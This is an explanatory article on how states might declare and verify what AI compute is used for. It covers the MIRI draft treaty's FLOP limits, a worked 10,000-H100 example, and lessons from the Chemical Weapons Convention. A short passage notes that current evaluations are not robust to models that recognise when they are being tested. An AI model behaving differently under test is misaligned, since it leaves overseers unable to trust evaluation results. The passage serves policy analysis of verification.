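# Declaring and Explaining What AI Compute Was Used For

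## What is a purpose declaration for AI compute, and when would a state need one?

A purpose declaration is a state's statement of what a given amount of computing work is for, or was for. The idea is part of proposals for international agreements that would limit the training of powerful AI systems but allow other uses of the same hardware. No such agreement is in force. Under the proposals, a government with a large computing cluster would have to tell other governments, or an inspectorate, what the machines are doing, such as answering users' questions or forecasting the weather. It might do this when it registers the cluster, or later, when someone notices activity that does not fit the registration.

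### Chips, FLOP and the work they do

AI chips are processors that carry out many simple arithmetic operations at once. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and proposals often count other chips in "H100-equivalents". One addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The number of FLOP measures the size of a computation, much as kilowatt-hours measure electricity use. "Compute" means both this processing work and the capacity to do it.

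A current AI model is a list of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Inference means running the model to produce outputs. The chips turn a user's text into numbers, multiply these by the parameters in layer after layer, and produce a likely next fragment of text, called a token. This takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token and does not change the parameters.

In training, the chips make the same forward pass and compare the result with the right answer. They then work backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust each one slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

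Developers train models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, usually takes the most compute. In it, the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task or a style of behaviour, with far less data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, so a reinforcement learning run can occupy many chips with work that looks exactly like serving customers.

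All of these jobs, and much of scientific computing, consist mainly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers in parallel. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly updates the pressure, temperature and wind in each one. A protein simulation does something similar with the forces between atoms. A government can buy one cluster and switch it between all these jobs by loading different software, without changing the building or the chips.

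### Rules on objects, amounts and purposes

The simplest arms control rules limit the number of objects. A treaty might cap how many AI chips each side may have, or how many may be in one place outside inspected sites. An inspector who can find the chips can check compliance by counting them, without knowing what they compute. But a limit low enough to prevent dangerous training would also take away the chips that hospitals and weather services use.

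A rule on amounts limits FLOP. It fits the danger better, since training compute is one of the main things that determine how capable a model becomes. But the limits in actual proposals apply to *training* FLOP, so someone has to decide which of a cluster's computations were training before anyone can say that it exceeded the limit.

Under a rule on purposes, using the same chips for the same amount of work can be lawful or unlawful, depending on what the work is for. The best-known rule of this type is the general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It prohibits toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes.

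The "purpose" of a computing job covers both whether the job changed a model's parameters and why the state ran it. An inspector with enough access could in principle establish the first, but the second is harder. For example, a cluster may run only inference for a month, and its owner may then use the outputs to train a new model somewhere else. A declaration of "inference" would be accurate but would omit the plan to use the outputs for training, which is what the other parties most wanted to know.

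### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete treaty text. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and believe that companies are on course to build superintelligent AI before anyone has worked out how to control it.

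The MIRI draft agreement combines all three kinds of rule. Its limits on amounts ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP but below these limits need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities, and smaller runs need neither. Its rule on objects forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, so in practice a state must declare every larger cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold is well above a hobbyist's computer but well below a commercial data centre.

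These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have covered both. They defend the caution because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. They also use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability level that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take about 10²³ in two years. They therefore propose restricting research on better training methods as well, which they concede is controversial and normally a bad idea.

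A state would need to know what compute is used for because the rules make exceptions for some uses. Inference on existing models stays lawful, so monitors first establish whether a cluster's chips are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues also want explicit exceptions for application-specific AI such as self-driving cars, which would permit some training. Medium-sized training runs would need approval, and inspectors would check that the developer used only approved methods.

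A stricter treaty could avoid most of this classifying by requiring states to dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a government that broke such a treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep the benefits of present AI, and they accept that a violator could then move much faster. Leaving the chips in place is why states would need purpose declarations. A state would make one when it registers a cluster, when it seeks approval for a medium-sized training run, and if its machines did something the registration does not account for.

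The permission for inference is also conditional. The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues assume that existing models are not dangerous enough for their use to need control. If a model could already cause a catastrophe by being run, or could do much of the work of AI research, they write, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. Declaring that compute was used only to run existing models would then no longer be enough.

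### Ten thousand chips for thirty days

Suppose a state has joined such an agreement and declared a cluster of 10,000 H100s, registered for inference. Over 30 days, the other parties observe that the site draws high, steady power. The chips alone would use about 7 megawatts at full load. Use of a public inference service usually rises in the afternoon and falls at night, so steady power looks more like one long job. This is an anomaly, an observation that does not fit the declaration and may or may not indicate a violation.

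How much could the cluster have computed? The sum multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the time, and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the software actually achieves. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 TFLOP/s) for the 16-bit numbers common in training, and 30 days are 2,592,000 seconds:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed

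2.6 × 10²⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation

Large training runs commonly reach about 40% utilisation, so the lower figure is more realistic for training with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the chip's peak speed doubles. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation when they estimate the cost of training runs, and on those assumptions the month's total is again 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

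Even the lower figure is ten times the limit set by the draft's ban. The table shows how long two clusters would take to reach each limit with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

| Limit in the MIRI draft agreement | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: approval and monitoring begin | 18 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP: ban on further training of an existing model | 6 months | 7 hours |
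| 10²⁴ FLOP: ban on any training run | 5 years | 2.9 days |

The left-hand column shows the reason for the 16-chip rule, which is that a cluster of that size would need five years to break the main ban. The right-hand column shows that a violation would take up only a small part of the month. A thousand of the 10,000 chips could also pass 10²⁴ FLOP by training for the whole 30 days while the other nine thousand served customers, so an explanation that was true of nine-tenths of the cluster could still conceal a prohibited run.

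The sum gives capacity only. It establishes that the state could have broken the agreement, and the power reading adds that the chips were busy. Asked to explain, the state might offer any of these accounts:

- The cluster was running existing models, on a large backlog of work that did not depend on the time of day. At 40% utilisation with a 70-billion-parameter model, this would mean about 73 trillion tokens in the month, a volume that should have left requests, customers and stored outputs behind.
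- Engineers were fine-tuning existing models, in separate runs that each stayed under 10²³ FLOP. The state would be admitting that its registration was wrong, and that it had not sought approval for any run above 10²².
- Scientists had borrowed the machines for climate or molecular simulations. This is lawful under the draft, though again it is not what the state registered.
- A private company or a foreign customer had rented the chips, and the government does not know what they ran.
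- The work was military or otherwise secret, and the state will say only that it was not training.
- Technicians were stress-testing the hardware, or the power readings are wrong.

Each of these could be true, and a state with something to hide could offer any of them. If true, each should have left different evidence, such as customer records, saved copies of a fine-tuned model or a published forecast. A government might be willing to show more of this evidence in some cases than in others.

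### Where diplomacy stands

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The US and China, which they would put in charge of it, have begun to talk about AI, but on narrower subjects. According to China's commerce ministry, the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, where the two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. It was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to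 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). This was still unclear on 17 November, when EconoTimes also found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that the US side expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,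 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue. A Caixin commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), still described the next round as scheduled for November.

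None of these accounts mentions verification of compute. The closest is a Chinese commentary on the November agenda by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue") proposes rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what should happen if it fails to. These rules would require disclosure, but only about models that have escaped control, so a government could follow them all without revealing what its clusters are for. Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes cited before the summit, thought cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that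 distrust could hinder even that.

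## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention ban a purpose instead of a list of substances?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in effect since 1997, bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. Its central definition, in Article II(1)(a), counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients of toxic chemicals) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". These two clauses together are called the general-purpose criterion.

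The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. That includes nerve gas, but also chlorine, most pesticides and many medicines. A drum of chlorine at a waterworks therefore falls outside the treaty's definition of a weapon only because of its purpose.

### Intent, type and quantity

The first test is what the holder intends. Article II(9) permits four groups of purposes:

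- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuels and lubricants;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The treaty has no matching list of forbidden purposes. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, it defines only what remains allowed. (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague.)

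The second test is whether the type and quantity fit the stated purpose. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, police may not use nerve gas to catch escaped prisoners, even though law enforcement is a permitted purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs a little mustard gas, but a hundred tonnes would fail the test even if the director's stated purpose was sincere. The second test doesn't require establishing anyone's state of mind, so it is a check on what the holder says about the first.

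A chemical that fails either test is itself a chemical weapon, even if it is in a storage tank rather than a shell or bomb. The state must declare and destroy it.

### Why the drafters did not use a closed list

Diplomats first tried to control poison gas by controlling substances. In 1920 the French delegate René Viviani told a League of Nations committee that preventing the use of gas would require preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than preventing the manufacture of guns (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Two years later, a subcommittee at the Washington Naval Conference decided that industry already used several war gases too widely for governments to restrict their manufacture. Some delegates thought laws could at least limit quantities, but the majority considered even this impracticable, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

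The question came up again in 1925, when the American senator Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war. A technical committee consulted scientists, whose answers appear in Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015). Professor Mayer of the Collège de France said that most of the substances were common materials that industry made in bulk. Professor Zanetti of Columbia said that a chemical factory could switch to war gases "almost overnight". The committee also worried that an export ban would leave countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to those with one. It unanimously rejected the idea, and the conference settled for the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas in war but not its manufacture or stockpiling.

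The solution came from preparations for the League's disarmament conference. In May 1932, according to *A Century of Chemical Weapons* (Zanders, 2015), a special commission rejected definitions based on toxicity or chemical composition. It proposed to cover all toxic chemicals, present and future, and to exempt a limited number of legitimate purposes. A British draft treaty of March 1933 banned substances suited only to chemical warfare, apart from small amounts for research, medicine and protective experiments. It made substances with both peaceful and military uses illegal only if the holder had "intent to use them in violation" of the ban.

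The conference failed, and governments adopted stricter wording sixty years later. Under the British draft, a dual-use chemical was lawful until someone showed a bad intention, whereas the 1993 treaty treats it as a weapon unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the amounts fit that purpose. The treaty does not specify who must prove what in a dispute, but a state that offers no purpose cannot rely on the exception.

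A closed list would also have gone out of date. Robinson and Meselson (1993), in *The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that the definition covers many millions of known chemicals, of which the treaty lists 14 families and 29 individual substances for international control. The original list did not include the Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. Pearson (2002), in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, argued that this was not a gap, because the general-purpose criterion already covered them. Member states added the Novichoks to the list only in 2019, the year after an attacker used one in Salisbury, England.

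### What the schedules are for

The lists, called schedules, determine what governments report and where inspectors go. The OPCW says they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 contains the established warfare agents, which have almost no other use. Under the criteria in the OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018), Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The table, which follows Robinson and Meselson, gives the yearly production at which a plant comes to the inspectors' attention.

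| Category | Example | Plant must declare | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Above 10 kg, production only at one special site per state | Close surveillance of that site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | From 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | A limited number of sites per state |
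| Most other unscheduled organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes | A limited number of sites per state |
| Unscheduled inorganic chemicals | Chlorine | No requirement | None |

These figures are thresholds for reporting and inspection, except in Schedule 1, where a state may hold no more than a tonne in total. A company can legally make 50 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical for industry, but it has to report the production and admit inspectors. A government that makes 50 kilograms of the same chemical for a weapon violates the treaty, even if that amount falls below every threshold.

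### Thiodiglycol for ink or for mustard gas

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes and the main precursor of sulphur mustard, a blistering agent used in the First World War. Plants that handle more than 1 tonne a year must declare it, and those that handle more than 10 tonnes are subject to routine inspections.

Suppose a company declares that it uses 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ballpoint-pen ink. The stated purpose is industrial, so it is permitted. If a tenth of the ink is thiodiglycol, the company should be making 200 tonnes of ink a year, enough for 400 million pens at half a gram each. A large manufacturer could sell that many. It would also have bought dye and pen casings and been paid for the pens, so an inspector has several independent ways to check the explanation.

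Iraq bought far more thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Bank records suggest that foreign suppliers shipped at least 3,225 tonnes, according to *The Chemical Weapons Programme*, a history of Iraq's chemical weapons by UNMOVIC, the last UN inspectorate for Iraq. Iraq declared that it had turned 2,848 tonnes into mustard gas between 1981 and 1990, or about 285 tonnes a year. On the assumptions above, that would have made ink for 5.7 billion pens a year in a country of about 16 million people, or roughly one new pen per person per day. A claim that the chemical was for ink would have failed the quantity test, even without evidence of what the government intended.

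No treaty at the time required Iraq to give an explanation, because the Geneva Protocol restricted only the use of chemical weapons. UNMOVIC (2005) records that several governments began to license exports of precursors in 1984, after a UN mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq War.

The same figures show a weakness in the quantity test. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of 188 tonnes of Iraq's thiodiglycol and saw evidence that another 120 tonnes had been lost in the 1991 war. Together with the 2,848 tonnes that went into mustard gas, that accounts for 3,156 tonnes and leaves 69 missing. The missing amount is only 2% of the imports, but it is almost seven times the amount that would make a plant subject to inspection today. The import figure is also uncertain, because Iraq described 350 tonnes of it as only "probably supplied".

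Chlorine is an even harder case. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes it as an unscheduled chemical that is very widely used in industry and has recently been used as a weapon. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm people. A city's water supply can use many tonnes of it, so a few missing cylinders would not stand out in the accounts. The quantity test works best where legitimate demand is small compared with what a weapons programme needs.

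### Can anyone inspect intent?

The objection to the criterion is that inspectors cannot determine a chemical's purpose by sampling it. The same plant may serve both permitted and prohibited purposes, and a government that holds a chemical for legitimate reasons today may change its mind next year. Zanetti's remark about overnight conversion was an early version of this objection.

Iraq's early work shows how hard it can be to infer purpose from small quantities. Between 1971 and 1973, an army laboratory at Al Rashad, near Baghdad, made small amounts of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. Armies need such amounts to calibrate detectors and test protective clothing, and even decades later the UN inspection body UNMOVIC could not determine whether the laboratory's work had been for defense or for weapons. By 1982, the same site could make 430 kilograms of mustard gas a day.

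Defenders of the criterion reply that intent leaves physical and commercial traces. Al Rashad's next owner, the Al Hazen Institute, planned industrial production, and UNMOVIC thought its work showed signs of a weapons programme from the beginning. The institute bought laboratory equipment and analytical instruments together with known weapons precursors, and pilot-scale equipment together with kilograms of precursors. The layout of the plants it was building near Samarra suited producing warfare agents. Any one of these facts might have had an innocent explanation, but the combination is much harder to explain.

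A buyer's identity is useful evidence only if someone also tracks what happens to the goods. UNMOVIC notes that the Samarra site was also known as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. An exporter who checked only the buyer's name would have found nothing wrong, and an inspector would have had to check how much pesticide the site actually produced.

The reply is convincing for a programme that has reached industrial scale, but much less so for laboratory research or for a stock that a government keeps in case it changes its mind. UNMOVIC also had advantages that ordinary inspectors lack: Iraq had lost a war, made detailed declarations under pressure, and let inspectors interview its scientists.

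### Unscheduled chemicals and national laws

The OPCW checks only part of what the treaty prohibits. Daniel Feakes wrote in UNIDIR's *The CWC Review Conference* (2002) that international inspectors deal mainly with scheduled chemicals and governments must police the rest. The inspectors' sampling equipment could detect only scheduled chemicals, and states did not have to report transfers of any others. Some governments were trying to restrict the whole treaty to scheduled chemicals.

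Inspectors can visit plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, but the treaty caps the combined number of visits to these and Schedule 3 plants at between three and twenty per country per year. Pearson, reporting on a workshop of officials and outside experts, asked whether the 24 hours allowed for each visit was long enough.

National law is meant to fill this gap. Each member must ensure that people within its jurisdiction use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. To do this, it needs a law that contains the general-purpose criterion and an authority to enforce it. By the end of 2001, only 111 of 145 members had told the OPCW which authority was responsible, and Feakes found that many had no implementing law at all. He warned that a country that outlaws only the scheduled chemicals could become a safe haven for people who make weapons from other chemicals. More countries have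 passed laws since then, but the division of labour is unchanged.

The treaty does provide a stronger tool: a member that suspects a violation may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. Challenge inspections are the main international means of checking an undeclared site before anyone uses a weapon, but no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, so there is no record by which to judge them.

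### Tear gas and sedatives

The longest disputes have been about the permitted purposes. Tear gas and similar riot control agents have their own clause, in which states promise not to use them "as a method of warfare". In 1994 the American negotiator Stephen Ledogar told the Senate that these agents were therefore not chemical weapons. On that reading, a government could stockpile tear gas in any form and quantity as long as it didn't use the gas in war.

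Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and Justin Smith disagreed in a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They argued that tear gas is a toxic chemical because it temporarily incapacitates people, so the general-purpose criterion applies. They then tested a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas against the four permitted purposes. The shells have no peaceful use. A few might help train troops in protective gear, but that would not justify a stockpile. They saw no other military use that would not amount to chemical warfare, and police do not use howitzers for riot control. The stockpile is therefore a chemical weapon, although the same chemical in a police force's hand grenades is not.

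Their reading fits the text better because the treaty lists riot control among the permitted purposes, which would be unnecessary if the criterion did not cover riot control agents. The Harvard Sussex Program's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (1994) likewise treated the separate clause as an extra safeguard.

"Law enforcement" is a harder problem, because the treaty does not specify whose law is meant or where it may be enforced. A government fighting a civil war could call its opponents criminals and use tear gas against them. Chayes and colleagues proposed limiting the term to enforcement within a state's recognised jurisdiction and excluding anything that would otherwise count as a method of warfare, but the treaty text does not contain these limits.

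The same uncertainty affected chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics. The treaty does not name them, though the OPCW holds that the criterion applies to any that meet the definition of a toxic chemical. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The treaty's members did not rule on such use until December 2021, when a majority decided, over Russia's opposition, that spraying these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement. Chemical analysis could not have settled either dispute, because members disagreed about how much a permitted purpose allows.

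### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar test. In the U.S. government's paraphrase, it bans microbes and toxins whose type or amount has "no justification" in medicine, protection or other peaceful work. This clause does not mention intent, so the judgement depends on whether a peaceful purpose could justify what the state holds. Quantity is weaker evidence here than in chemistry, because a laboratory can keep a single vial of microbes and grow a large stock from it later.

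The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and no routine inspections. In September 1994 its members agreed to negotiate measures to strengthen it (Dando and Whitby, 2024, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*), but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. When the Soviet government blamed tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, no international body had a standing right to go and check.

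## Can a purpose test be carried over from chemicals to computing?

Several proposals for AI agreements take the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, mainly for its institutions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to its supply controls and on-site inspections, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) to its schedules and challenge inspections. An AI agreement could also borrow the general-purpose criterion. A version for compute might read:

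> Parties may carry out large-scale computing only if they intend it for permitted purposes and its kind and amount are consistent with those purposes.

This wording is hypothetical. The drafters would have to define "large-scale", perhaps as computing on more than 16 H100-equivalents, and list the permitted purposes, such as running existing models or scientific simulation. A state that did large-scale computing without a permitted purpose would then be in violation by default, as it is with chemicals.

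### Amount and kind

Amount carries over best, because an inspector who knows the number and type of chips can calculate the most computing they could have done in a month, and the compute needed for many tasks is known. Suppose the state with 10,000 H100s explains its month of steady power use by saying that its engineers were fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of text. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that job takes 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the cluster could have done in about 18 minutes. The job is far too small to explain a month of computing, just as making ink was too small a use to explain Iraq's supply of thiodiglycol. An inspector can therefore reject the explanation without knowing the state's motives.

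The count depends on the number format, so the MIRI draft agreement uses either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The comparison is weaker when the stated task has no fixed size. A country needs only so many pens, but a weather service can use about eight times the compute for the same forecast by halving its grid spacing, which requires four times as many cells and about twice as many time steps. A state that runs existing models can likewise claim almost any volume of requests. In these cases the total rules out very little, and the inspector needs evidence that the work took place.

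The dangerous amount of compute also changes over time, unlike that of mustard gas. The MIRI draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of up to 60-fold. At the 60-fold rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²² in a year, not far above the level at which the draft starts to require approval. Using a model also takes far less hardware than making it. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. So once a dangerous model exists, a quantity test is about as weak as it is for microbes.

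The test of kind carries over to computing in part. An inspector can identify sarin from a sample, and sarin has almost no peaceful use. The nearest equivalent in computing is whether a job changed a model's parameters. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that optimises parameters by gradient-based or other learning methods, whatever the model is for. It also allows only approved methods in medium-sized runs, which is a more specific test of kind.

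But training is a normal commercial activity, so identifying it reveals much less about its purpose than identifying sarin does. Training is also harder to identify. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. They would have to rely on records, or on devices that monitor the chips as they work.

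### Intent

A purpose test works best when the holder of a material knows what will happen to it. Making ink uses up thiodiglycol, but a trained model remains after its first use, and its owner can copy it, modify it and use it for something else. Barnett puts the size of the leading open models at about one terabyte each, and thinks a state might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy.

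In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that a laboratory could repurpose drug-discovery models to engineer pathogens with no outward sign. The same problem affects agreements to share AI knowledge or chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect the risk of later misuse to remain the main limit on such agreements, even with better verification tools.

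A developer may also train a dangerously capable model without meaning to. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by capability, but they write that nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training, so they use FLOP as a proxy. Testing a model after training is not conclusive either. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), current evaluations are not robust to models that can recognise a test, so their results can only justify further investigation by inspectors.

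A company that sets out to train a better coding assistant might accidentally produce a model that can do much of the work of AI research, whereas an ink factory does not produce mustard gas by accident. Under a test of intent, the company would have complied throughout. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and so is not meant to stop anyone from making such a laser by accident. Their own draft agreement is meant to prevent accidents too, so Article I also bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, regardless of motive.

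### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) helps explain why states could agree on inspections for chemicals. It argues that the prospects for arms control depend on two properties of a technology.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on how much the technology differs physically between the two uses, whether it is developed and deployed differently for each, and how fast an owner can convert it from one to the other. When distinguishability is low, states need intrusive monitoring to catch violations.

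*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors are likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement, so states resist letting them in. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely used falls into a "dead zone", where only intrusive inspections would work but governments will not accept them.

Vaynman and Volpe checked this against 24 weapons technologies. The table gives some of their cases.

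| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: no agreements |

A technology can move between these groups, as rockets did. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked for extensive inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

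Military and civilian chemical technology are hard to tell apart, and the technology is used throughout civilian industry, but chemical weapons had only a narrow role in armed forces. Inspectors could therefore look closely at chemical plants without learning much about a country's other weapons. The main resistance to inspections came from companies that wanted to protect trade secrets.

AI compute looks worse on both properties. Converting a cluster requires only a software change. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who checks a single training run could learn how fast a state can mobilise compute and which sites support its national security work.

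Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, although their data leave out components such as microprocessors. In their 2025 chapter, they call proposals for an AI version of the nuclear inspectorate "fundamentally flawed". The American think tank NIPP (2026) similarly argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that treating it as a class of weapons to count and cap is a category error.

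These objections apply less to limits on training than to a purpose test. The MIRI draft restricts large training runs by anyone, so an inspector does not need to know whether the customer is an army or a hospital. Large clusters are also easier to find than biological laboratories because they draw a lot of power and because, as Barnett notes, relatively few data centres hold most of the world's AI computing capacity.

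Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but could after about five years of serious effort, using hardware and software that check compliance without exposing the work. Daley is less sure, and considers it unproven that such methods would hold up against a hostile state. Even if they did, inspectors applying a purpose test would again have to ask at every inspection whether the work was military.

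### Presuming the purpose

The MIRI draft presumes intent. Article I forbids states from seeking superintelligence "by any means", and the draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". On its own, this ban on a purpose would be hard to enforce, because a government caught with an illegal 10²⁵ FLOP training run could reply that it had only wanted a better medical assistant.

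Article II(2)(a) removes that defence. AI development that breaks the limits in Article IV without authorisation from the coalition's technical body "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The clause provides no way to rebut the assumption. Inspectors need to establish only what the state trained, how much compute it used and whether it had permission.

Purpose still matters, but mostly when a state asks for permission. The technical body may approve exceptions for applied AI even above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The table compares how the two designs would treat some difficult cases.

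| Case | Purpose test | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A firm fine-tunes a translation model with 2 × 10²² FLOP and does not report it | Lawful, if translation is a permitted purpose and the amount fits | Violation, possibly with a presumed aim of superintelligence |
| A permitted run produces a model with unexpected, dangerous abilities | No violation | No violation, but the technical body can pause monitored runs |
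| A state runs an existing model to produce data for a secret training project | Violation, if others can show the plan | No training limit broken until the secret project exceeds one |
| A state seeks superintelligence through runs below 10²² FLOP | Violation, if others can show the aim | Violation of Article I, but without the presumption |

The translation case shows how broad the presumption could be. If the reporting and approval rules in Article IV count as "limits", a firm that neglects its paperwork is legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and the coalition's responses to such a project range from sanctions to disrupting it. Scher and colleagues also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers. They could apply the presumption only to runs large enough to be banned outright and treat an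 unreported smaller run as a lesser violation. That would keep most of the deterrent, and inspectors would not have to accuse a firm of trying to build superintelligence when nobody believes it is.

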